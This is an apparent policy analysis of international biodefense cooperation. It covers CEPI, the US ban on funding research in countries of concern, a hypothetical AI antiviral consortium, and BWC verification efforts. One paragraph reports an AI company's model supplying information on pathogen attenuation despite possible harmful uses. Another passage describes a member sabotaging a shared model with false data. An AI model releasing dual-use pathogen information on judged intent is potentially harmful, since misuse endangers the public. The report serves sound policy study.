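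Ownership rules matter most when a drug is scarce. In the simplest arrangement, each member keeps what it brings, and the consortium owns what the members create together and licenses it to all of them. Companies that have already spent heavily on a product will resist this. CEPI says it can often negotiate better terms for poorer countries when it has funded a technology from an early stage or paid much of the later cost. Governments that want guaranteed access should therefore start funding development early.

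Access terms should specify the price and the event that triggers them, such as a WHO emergency declaration. Members also need somewhere to make the drug, because a right to buy doses is worth little if every factory is in a country that has banned exports. CEPI's manufacturing network had five partners in 2025, across Latin America, Africa and Asia.

### How far CEPI covers deliberate attacks

CEPI's membership crosses political divisions. Norway, India, two foundations and the World Economic Forum founded it, and more than 30 governments have contributed, according to CEPI's *Our Investors*. CEPI opened an office in Shanghai in 2020, and by June 2021 it had committed up to $360.5 million to a COVID-19 vaccine from the Chinese company Clover. It also lists Russia among the countries that have engaged with or endorsed the 100 Days Mission.

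Money is less certain. Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks* reports that CEPI needs $3.6 billion for its new strategy and had secured $1.1 billion. The United States has given $217 million, about 6% of all contributions. But KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025), updated in August 2026, reports that the Trump administration has provided no regular funding, although Congress keeps appropriating it. (The government did pledge $50 million to a separate CEPI appeal for Ebola research.)

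In its first biosecurity strategy, CEPI (2024) said that the 100 Days Mission applies to any epidemic threat, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. In its 2027 strategy, CEPI promises to prepare for AI-generated pathogens, including "viruses designed maliciously to harm society." However, that strategy focuses on viruses, so it offers little against anthrax, which is bacterial, or against toxins. CEPI also focuses on vaccines and other biologics, so a broad-spectrum antiviral pill would probably fall outside its mission.

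CEPI says that security and defense officials have seldom recognized how its work could help against a deliberate attack, and it is trying to build closer ties with them. Those ties would make CEPI more useful in an attack but could also make it look less neutral. It would be easier for Russia to accuse a vaccine body that worked closely with Western defense ministries than a purely civilian one.

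CEPI can do little to reassure states about one another's biodefense programs, because contributing to it does not require a government to open its military laboratories to outsiders.

### Recent proposals for cooperation

Article X of the BWC already calls for something close to a countermeasure consortium. Members in a position to do so must cooperate, "individually or together with other States or international organisations," in developing biology to prevent disease. Members also have a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Neither phrase sets a minimum level of cooperation. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela argue that sanctions, particularly American ones, violate the article. The accused governments reply that they cooperate extensively and do not block legitimate trade.

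Since 2011, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have been encouraged to report on this cooperation every two years, but Shearer and colleagues counted only 39 reports, from 12 countries, the EU and an international partnership against weapons of mass destruction. A database matches offers of help with requests. Offers are public, but only BWC members can see requests, partly because a request can reveal a weakness.

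Canada and the Philippines have proposed a 20-member steering group to manage cooperation, with a voluntary trust fund and extra staff. The idea had broad support in December 2024 but did not win consensus. Such a group could link a consortium to the treaty and give countries outside the consortium a place to raise complaints. A voluntary fund is unlikely to pay for drug development.

INHR's 20 recommendations come from a dialogue among experts from 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Four concern international cooperation. Under these, governments would give the BWC a source of scientific advice on AI, discuss possible agreements, name an official contact for technical questions and share information about threats. None of the four proposes joint research on countermeasures. The participants spoke for themselves and not for their governments, but a list of official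 contacts would be an easy first step toward a consortium, because scientists in rival countries would know whom to contact.

The German Marshall Fund's *Operational Biosecurity Diplomacy* (2026) recommends bringing experts in biology and biotechnology into diplomacy more systematically. This is mainly a staffing proposal, but a consortium that included rivals would depend on it, because a diplomat without scientific help could not tell whether a partner's request for a dataset was routine or alarming.

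### The American ban on funding research in countries of concern

The main American obstacle to these consortia is the July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research, which now bars federal agencies from funding life sciences research done in a "country of concern," or outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. Unlike the policy's rules on dangerous gain-of-function research, this ban applies no matter how safe the work is.

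The policy does not name any countries. It gave the director of national intelligence and three cabinet secretaries until November 17, 2026, to draw up a list and publish it "as appropriate." China and Russia are very likely to be on it.

The government reasons that research abroad should not threaten American health, safety, or economic or national security, and that federally funded work must meet American oversight standards. This is a strong argument against paying for experiments on dangerous viruses in a rival's laboratory, where American officials could not enforce those standards.

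This argument is weaker against computational work, which the policy prohibits only if an entity of concern is involved. An American agency could therefore pay a German team to design a hypothetical virus, if the team's institution met American standards, but could not pay a Chinese laboratory to help design an antiviral drug.

Economic security is a separate difficulty. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, who favor cooperation with selected partners, describe China's growing strength in biotechnology and drug manufacturing as a challenge to American security. Officials who share that view might oppose a joint drug program even if they were certain that nobody could use it for weapons.

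The policy says it does not prohibit international collaboration, so American and Chinese scientists can still read each other's published results. It is less clear whether a federal agency could pay for the American half of a joint project if China paid for the other half. The policy defines the banned research by where it takes place and who conducts it, which suggests the agency could. But it also refers more broadly to research "involving" entities of concern. Given the penalties, a cautious university would probably stay out unless the agency's guidance clearly allowed the arrangement.

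If the United States contributed to a common account that also paid a laboratory in Shanghai, nobody could tell whose money had gone there. A consortium could keep American money in a separate account, or private foundations could pay for work with rival countries, since the ban covers only federal funding. The government could also exempt computational research on countermeasures when it next revises the policy, which it must review at least every four years.

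### An invented consortium for antiviral drugs

Suppose five allied governments, one rival and eight other countries want to build an AI model for finding broad-spectrum antivirals. The model would predict which compounds will block proteins that many related viruses share. The eight other countries would host trials and manufacture the drugs.

The model is meant for defense, but someone could use it to predict which changes would let a virus escape a drug, so the members have to decide who may see what.

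| Item | Allied governments | Rival government | Trial hosts and manufacturers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, budget, sites and project list | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Tests of compounds on harmless viral proteins | All results | All results | Results for drugs they handle | Results after patent filing |
| The AI model | Supervised use, no copy | Supervised use, no copy | Supervised use, no copy | A general description |
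| Joint laboratories | Permanent staff posts | Permanent staff posts, in return for posts in its own laboratory | Visits and training | Yearly report |
| Drugs that work, with safety data | Everything | Everything | Everything | Trial results |
| Changes that would defeat a drug | Notice of a problem and of its repair | The same notice | Details only for the company repairing the drug | A report after the repair |
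| National stockpiles and threat assessments | Shared outside the consortium, if at all | Not shared | Not shared | Not shared |

The row on changes that would defeat a drug is the hardest to agree on. Allied governments will want the details, since their soldiers may depend on the drug. But if the rival does not get them too, it will suspect that the consortium is a way of finding weaknesses in its defenses. Under the table's rule, only a small repair team and its supervising reviewers see the details. Every government gets the same notice, so each would know to buy an alternative. The rival would also learn that the allies' stockpile had a weakness, but it would have the same weakness because it would rely on the same drug.

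The model stays at one computing center, which logs questions and refuses to answer those about how to defeat a drug. Scientists from a rival country might reasonably fear that the host country would read their questions, so the center should be in a country that both sides trust, and a joint team should control the logs.

Storing the sensitive results in fewer places also reduces the risk of a leak. If 12 institutes held them and each had an independent 2% chance of a breach every year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 22% a year, compared with about 6% for three institutes.

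A hostile member could also sabotage the model with false data. Suppose this member contributes 1,000 measurements, 5% of them false, and other members repeat 60 chosen at random. If a repeat test always exposes a false result, the other members have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Honest laboratories make mistakes too, so one bad measurement should prompt more tests instead of an accusation.

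If the United States were one of the allies and the rival were on its list, the July policy could stop American agencies from taking part in this form. The United States might join only the allied part of the work and let another government run the part with the rival. American agencies would then see what the consortium published about the rival's laboratory, but they would lose their staff posts there, which would have reassured them most.

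### Whether pooling spreads dangerous skills

Joint research trains people, and some of them may later work for a weapons program. The risk depends on which skills they learn. A chemist who learns to find compounds that block a viral protein has not learned to grow or spread a virus. Handling live virus and predicting how it escapes a drug are much closer to what an attacker needs, so the consortium should limit that work to a few people and places.

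Pooling can even reduce the number of people with dangerous skills. If each of the 14 governments tested drugs on its own, 14 laboratories might work with live virus. If the governments worked together, they might need only two or three. This benefit disappears if each member insists on its own laboratory for prestige, or if members keep duplicate national programs in case the consortium fails.

The post-Soviet programs largely avoided the training problem because their main participants already had the skills. A new consortium could not rely on that and would have to turn away some capable applicants.

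### Whether an allied group looks like a bloc

The American restrictions make a consortium of allies more likely than one that includes rivals. China or Russia could regard such a consortium as a military bloc preparing its defenses before launching an attack. Publishing the project list and admitting outside reviewers would help ease that suspicion, but a rival could still see that only the allies would have any drug the consortium developed.

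The allies could address this by offering the finished drug to every country on the same terms. A promise to sell doses during a crisis would be hard to believe, because governments usually supply their own people first. Licensing the drug in advance and helping factories in nonmember countries learn to make it would be more convincing. CEPI has done this with a chikungunya vaccine for manufacturers in countries where the disease is common. The allies would lose some sales and could not use the drug as leverage in a later dispute, so some of them would probably object.

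## Checking a state's disclosures from outside

A government that reads another country's research agenda, pledge or list of joint projects still has to decide whether to believe it. The BWC gives the government no right to inspect, so it must rely on what it can observe from a distance and what the other country agrees to show.

Stiefel and colleagues use the term "enhanced transparency" for the range of options between today's CBMs and full verification, meaning a system of declarations and inspections like the one for chemical weapons. They do not argue for full verification, because experts still disagree about whether it would work in biology. They recommend six steps:

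1. Define a threat model, which describes the kinds of weapons program that the checks should detect.
2. Test whether AI analysis of public information can find signs of such a program.
3. Try out site visits in which the visitors collect samples and data without exposing trade secrets.
4. Modernize the CBM forms, and have the UN unit that collects them analyze them every year.
5. Create a joint assessment, part self-evaluation and part outside review, of how well each country carries out the treaty.
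6. Make the UN unit permanent and raise its budget from $2.1 million to $10 million a year, as a step toward a full BWC organization.

The site visits would best test a specific claim about a laboratory. The joint assessment is a weaker check because it would examine a country's laws and plans for preventing weapons work, which can be excellent even if the government runs a secret program.

The threat model is difficult to write. Many governments have their own but often keep them classified, and some experts fear that a shared one could become a guide to building a program or a list of things to hide. Stiefel and colleagues suggest describing what normal research looks like and investigating departures from it. This would reveal less, but AI-enabled biology changes so quickly that an honest laboratory using a new method might look abnormal.

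### Two ways to lie about a project

Suppose a government publishes the sample agenda entry for the vaccine project, which states that nobody makes live virus with the predicted changes. The government would be lying if its scientists were making the virus or using the model to design a weapon.

| Check | If scientists are secretly making the virus | If they are secretly designing a weapon on a computer |
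|---|---|---|
| Reading publications | May reveal staff whose skills do not fit the project | May reveal skills, but not how the team uses them |
| AI analysis of open sources | May detect unusual purchases or construction | Almost nothing |
| Scientific exchange | A resident visitor may notice closed rooms and odd routines | A visitor on the same team may learn what it asks the model |
| Peer review exercise | May reveal unsuitable equipment, in rooms the host opens | Only the records the host chooses to show |
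| Sampling during a visit | May detect the virus | Nothing |
| Inspection | Inspectors can compare samples, records and interviews | Logs and files, if inspectors find the right computers |

### Watching from a distance

Publications are the easiest place to start, because scientists build their careers on them. Analysts can see who works with whom, whether a laboratory's papers fit its declared purpose, and what is missing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb. Such gaps are harder to interpret in AI-enabled biology. If every laboratory withholds dangerous results under a common rule, honest and dishonest laboratories will stop publishing on the same subjects.

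AI can combine papers with patents, satellite pictures and trade records. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that the speed of AI analysis could partly make up for the BWC's lack of inspections. Trade records have helped expose a biological weapons program before. In 1995 UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with documents showing Iraq had imported more growth medium, the nutrient used to grow microbes, than civilian uses could explain. The documents were not proof, but Iraq soon admitted producing biological agents. It did not admit putting them into weapons until Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programs, defected that August.

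Designing an agent on a computer requires no comparable purchase. Even for laboratory work, public customs data show what a country imported but not which laboratory received it.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose that 10 of the world's 10,000 biological laboratories are doing weapons work, and that an AI system flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag nine guilty laboratories and about 100 innocent ones. Analysts could use the flags to decide what to ask about, but a government that treated each one as proof would make about eleven false accusations for every correct one.

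The best remote evidence of in silico research is probably in the logs of companies that provide AI models over the internet. Stiefel and colleagues point out that these logs record what a laboratory asked and when. But the logs of a project on vaccine escape would be as sensitive as its results. A defense laboratory would also probably run its models on its own computers, so no outside company would have a log.

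Even a company that can read every question its users ask may struggle to tell why they asked it. Nathan Paxton's *Trump-Xi Summit* (NTI, September 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic tried to judge the intent of users whose requests could have supported weapons development. Anthropic considered technical signs, such as whether the pathogen could cause a pandemic, and social signs, such as the user's institution and any attempt to hide a location. In one case, its model supplied information because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen, although the work could also have had harmful uses.

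### Going inside the laboratory

Through group meetings and casual conversation, a scientist on a long exchange can learn what a foreign team asks its model. But three people with a server could work down the corridor without the visitor ever meeting them.

Sampling is more intrusive. Visitors can swab equipment or collect air, dust and wastewater, then sequence all the genetic material they find without deciding beforehand what to look for. They could also test the staff's blood for signs of past infection, though many scientists would object.

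Samples taken at a laboratory contain no evidence of a design that exists only in a file, but they can help test a government's most important claim about such a design, which is that nobody has made it. Finding no trace of it in the samples would be useful evidence about that laboratory, but not about a contractor's laboratory somewhere else.

Sequencing everything would also show visitors which strains the laboratory is testing, and so which threats worry the government. A narrower test could look for one agent and ignore the rest, much as the sensor at the missile plant checked for only one thing. But visitors could look for a secret design only if they knew at least part of its sequence, which may be what the host is least willing to reveal.

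Inspectors with a right of access could also examine digital records. Stiefel and colleagues mention log files, successive versions of datasets and records of requests from a site's computers to outside AI services. These could show whether a team used its model as declared. Gaps in the records would be suspicious, but a complete log from one computer would not show what was done on another that nobody had disclosed.

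Inspectors also have to choose the right place. If a country has 200 laboratories and inspectors visit ten at random each year, a project hidden in one of them has a 5% chance of a visit in any year and about a 40% chance over ten years. A design team needs only an office, so inspectors would have no list of sites to choose from.

A challenge inspection, which one country demands because of a specific suspicion, does not rely on luck to find a violation. But if diplomats spend weeks arguing about access, the other country has time to hide evidence. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gained the right to demand such inspections in 1997 and did not use it in the following 25 years.

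### The visit to the Lugar Center

Peer review exercises, in which a country voluntarily opens laboratories or records to foreign experts, are the furthest that BWC members have gone together in practice toward checking disclosures from outside. France proposed them in 2011 and held the first in 2013. Stiefel and colleagues count 43 states that have taken part in six exercises, less than a quarter of the membership.

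Critics have called the exercises largely illusory because the hosts control the purpose, participants, procedure and access to the results. The exercises also have no common method, so they are hard to compare. Both criticisms are fair, but fewer countries would volunteer if hosts had less control.

In November 2018, Georgia hosted one of the more demanding visits at the Richard Lugar Center in Tbilisi, a public health laboratory that the US Defense Department had paid for. That September, a former Georgian security minister living in Moscow had published documents that he said showed deadly experiments on patients. In October, a Russian general accused the United States of using the center for secret weapons research.

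Georgia responded by inviting foreign experts for two days, and 22 came from 17 countries. One of them, the biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, wrote afterwards that the group had access to the whole site, examined documents and interviewed staff. The group concluded that the center was significantly transparent and saw nothing unusual for a legitimate laboratory of its kind. Georgia also invited Russia, which did not send anyone.

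The visit was good evidence against the claim that the center was an active weapons laboratory at the time, because it would have been difficult to hide such work from 22 specialists with access to every room. It was weaker evidence about the past, since Georgia had several weeks to prepare. A similar group today would also need to find out what the center's scientists had done with AI models, which it could not learn by touring the rooms.

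Russia did not attend but continued to make its accusations. It could reasonably have objected that the host had set the terms, but attending and then reporting what it was not allowed to see would have made its accusations more credible.

### The accusations about Ukraine

In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia began making accusations about US-supported laboratories there. Its UN ambassador told the Security Council about supposed plans to spread disease with migratory birds. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, replied that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine, and later said that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. The UN Secretary-General can order an inquiry into the alleged use of biological weapons, but not their alleged development.

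The United States had been open about the basic facts. It had worked with Ukraine's health ministry under a 2005 agreement, and said it had spent about $200 million on 46 laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites.

Russia invoked the BWC's consultation procedure, and members met in Geneva in late August and September. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions at length, but the meeting ended without an agreed conclusion. The only earlier consultation, in 1997, was also inconclusive. It concerned Cuba's accusation that the United States had dropped crop-eating insects on the island from an aircraft.

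Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all its members to investigate. On November 2, 2022, Russia and China voted in favor, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto.

The vote is poor evidence of what anyone believed about the laboratories, so the ten abstentions don't show that openness had failed to convince most of the Council. Norway and Ireland were among those abstaining, and neither was likely to believe the accusation. Some governments probably wanted to avoid taking sides, or to avoid voting against an investigation in principle.

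Russia's reaction could not be used to judge how transparent Ukraine was, because Russia benefited from the accusations and would probably have made them however open the program was. The reactions of others were more useful, and few other governments endorsed Russia's claims.

A longer public list of projects would have given Russia more titles to quote. A government can reduce that risk by having outsiders review its projects before anyone accuses it, because experts who first visit during a dispute will look as though the accused country chose them to clear its name.

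### Twenty-five years of talks about verification

The UN's inability to investigate Russia's claims dates back to 2001. In 1991, BWC members had set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, which identified 21 ways of checking compliance, from monitoring publications to visiting sites. Negotiators then worked on a binding protocol, but in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefense and commercial secrets at risk. Six weeks later, *The New York Times* revealed the three secret American projects, which showed that the government had specific secrets to protect when it rejected the draft.

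Serious discussion of verification resumed only after the 2022 review conference created a Working Group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says the group's task is to examine measures under seven topics, including transparency and compliance. The group works by consensus, so a single delegation can block its report.

On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." The announcement was a surprise because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw a political opening and noted that Russia had called the idea "brilliant." Fluegel also warned that AI was no panacea. An article in Responsible Statecraft suggested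 that the United States and Russia wanted to keep verification separate from the war in Ukraine.

*A very thin gruel, indeed*, by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders in The Trench, reports that little followed. The White House published no plan, and the United States submitted no working paper to the December session in Geneva, but it held a lunchtime event there on December 15. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed possible uses of AI, such as helping countries fill in their CBM forms, flagging worrying research and improving the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification again at the end, without linking it to AI. According to Zanders, the speakers avoided questions about how anyone would know such a system worked.

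CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) more generously treats the presence of such a senior official as a sign of serious political interest. Yet on the same day, Russia's procedural objections cut the annual meeting of BWC members from three days to one. Praising an American idea had required no concession from Russia, which was no easier to negotiate with than before.

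A shared AI system would also raise difficult questions about its training data, as CBW Events pointed out that month. Few confirmed examples of modern weapons programs exist, and members would argue about which to include. A government that knew what data the system was trained on might work out what it would miss. Most importantly, AI can analyze only the information that countries supply or that others can collect, and the BWC does not require countries to supply any.

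In February 2026 the Working Group reached a clear consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should create a new working group on compliance and verification. CBW Events reports that delegates had not decided whether to list specific measures for the new group to consider. After the August session, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported progress on a proposed body to advise members on science and technology, but deep disagreement over export controls on biological materials and equipment.

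At the start of December 2026, the Working Group had five days of negotiation left and no complete report. When the session opened on December 7, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. If they agreed, their recommendations would go to the 2027 conference, but no country would gain a new right to check another's biodefense work. The United States also appears not to have published a design for its AI system.

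In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). The BWC already covers AI-designed weapons, so a new ban would add most if it clearly covered designs that exist only on a computer, which are also the hardest to check.

### The case against expecting an agreement

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (August 2026), Lewis calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality. He argues that rivals negotiate seriously only when they share a fear, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that they must act on it. He sees no sign of this in China or Russia. China seems to think it can manage the risks without slowing down, and might enter talks mainly to hold back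 the United States. Lewis would also keep negotiations small and outside the UN, because every additional participant makes agreement harder.

The record in Geneva supports much of this. After four years of talks on verification, the clearest agreement is to continue them. The BWC itself is a partial counterexample, because dozens of countries signed it in 1972 without a biological crisis to prompt them. But they could do so partly because it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union soon violated it on a huge scale.

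Lewis also argues that biological weapons are hard to use and that AI does not change this, so states have little reason to want them. He wrongly treats two small incidents as the only uses, leaving out Japan's attacks on China and the anthrax letters of 2001, but his broader point resembles that of Cross and Carus. If he is right, the lack of an agreement matters less than supporters of one fear.

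His argument is a much weaker objection to voluntary openness. A government does not need China's consent to publish an agenda or invite visitors, and Georgia did not need Russia's. The argument does apply to any hope that rivals will reciprocate. Lewis recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own. A government that discloses first should expect rivals to demand more openness about the work they would learn most from, and to offer it where they have little to hide.

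### Signs that reassurance has worked

The most direct sign would be a change in a rival's official assessment, such as the US State Department's yearly judgment on whether other countries comply with the BWC. But such judgments also change for other reasons. In 2002 a senior American official said that Cuba had at least a limited offensive research effort. By 2004 US intelligence agencies were no longer sure, although Cuba had not opened its laboratories to them. Their view changed mostly because they had become more careful with thin evidence after their failure in Iraq.

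A small change might not appear in an official assessment. In the earlier example, publishing an agenda lowered a rival's estimate from 20% to 16%, but the phrase "possibly offensive" in a report would cover both figures.

Official assessments can also differ from what officials believe. In December 1991 Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet weapons program, joined a Soviet tour of American sites. By his own account, the tour convinced him that the United States had no offensive program, but the official report claimed the opposite. He emigrated to the United States the following year.

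A rival might respond with a declaration of its own. This shows that it is willing to publish something, perhaps to avoid looking more secretive than its competitor. As the Soviet CBM returns showed, a declaration is weak evidence of what a government is doing, and it is no better evidence of what the government believes. It is more informative if it reveals something the government had reason to keep secret, such as a project that foreign analysts did not know about.

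Fewer public accusations would be welcome, but accusations may stop because they are no longer politically useful. If Russia stopped talking about Ukrainian laboratories after a peace agreement, the agreement would be a more likely explanation than anything the laboratories had disclosed.

A rival that accepts an invitation to visit, or sends detailed questions about a particular project, probably thinks it could learn something. This is a better sign than a friendly statement because it takes effort and the visitors may find nothing to support an earlier accusation. They may also have come mainly to collect intelligence, and their next questions may help show whether they did. Experts who want to understand a project's purpose will ask who receives its results, while those looking for a weakness will keep asking which vaccines failed.

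If a rival cuts its biodefense program, it may feel safer, but it may also have less money or have moved the work somewhere secret.

Disclosure can also work even if none of these signs appears. Writing for NTI, Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis to argue that suspicion in one area of rivalry spreads to others. China might become more worried about American biodefense because the United States is trying to stay ahead in AI, even if a new research agenda has made China slightly less worried than it would otherwise have been.

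Researchers could look for that effect by comparing how a rival treats two similar countries, only one of which has opened its program. If accusations against both fall together, disclosure probably was not the reason. The comparison would be crude, because few countries have large biodefense programs and those that choose to open them may already have better relations with the rival.
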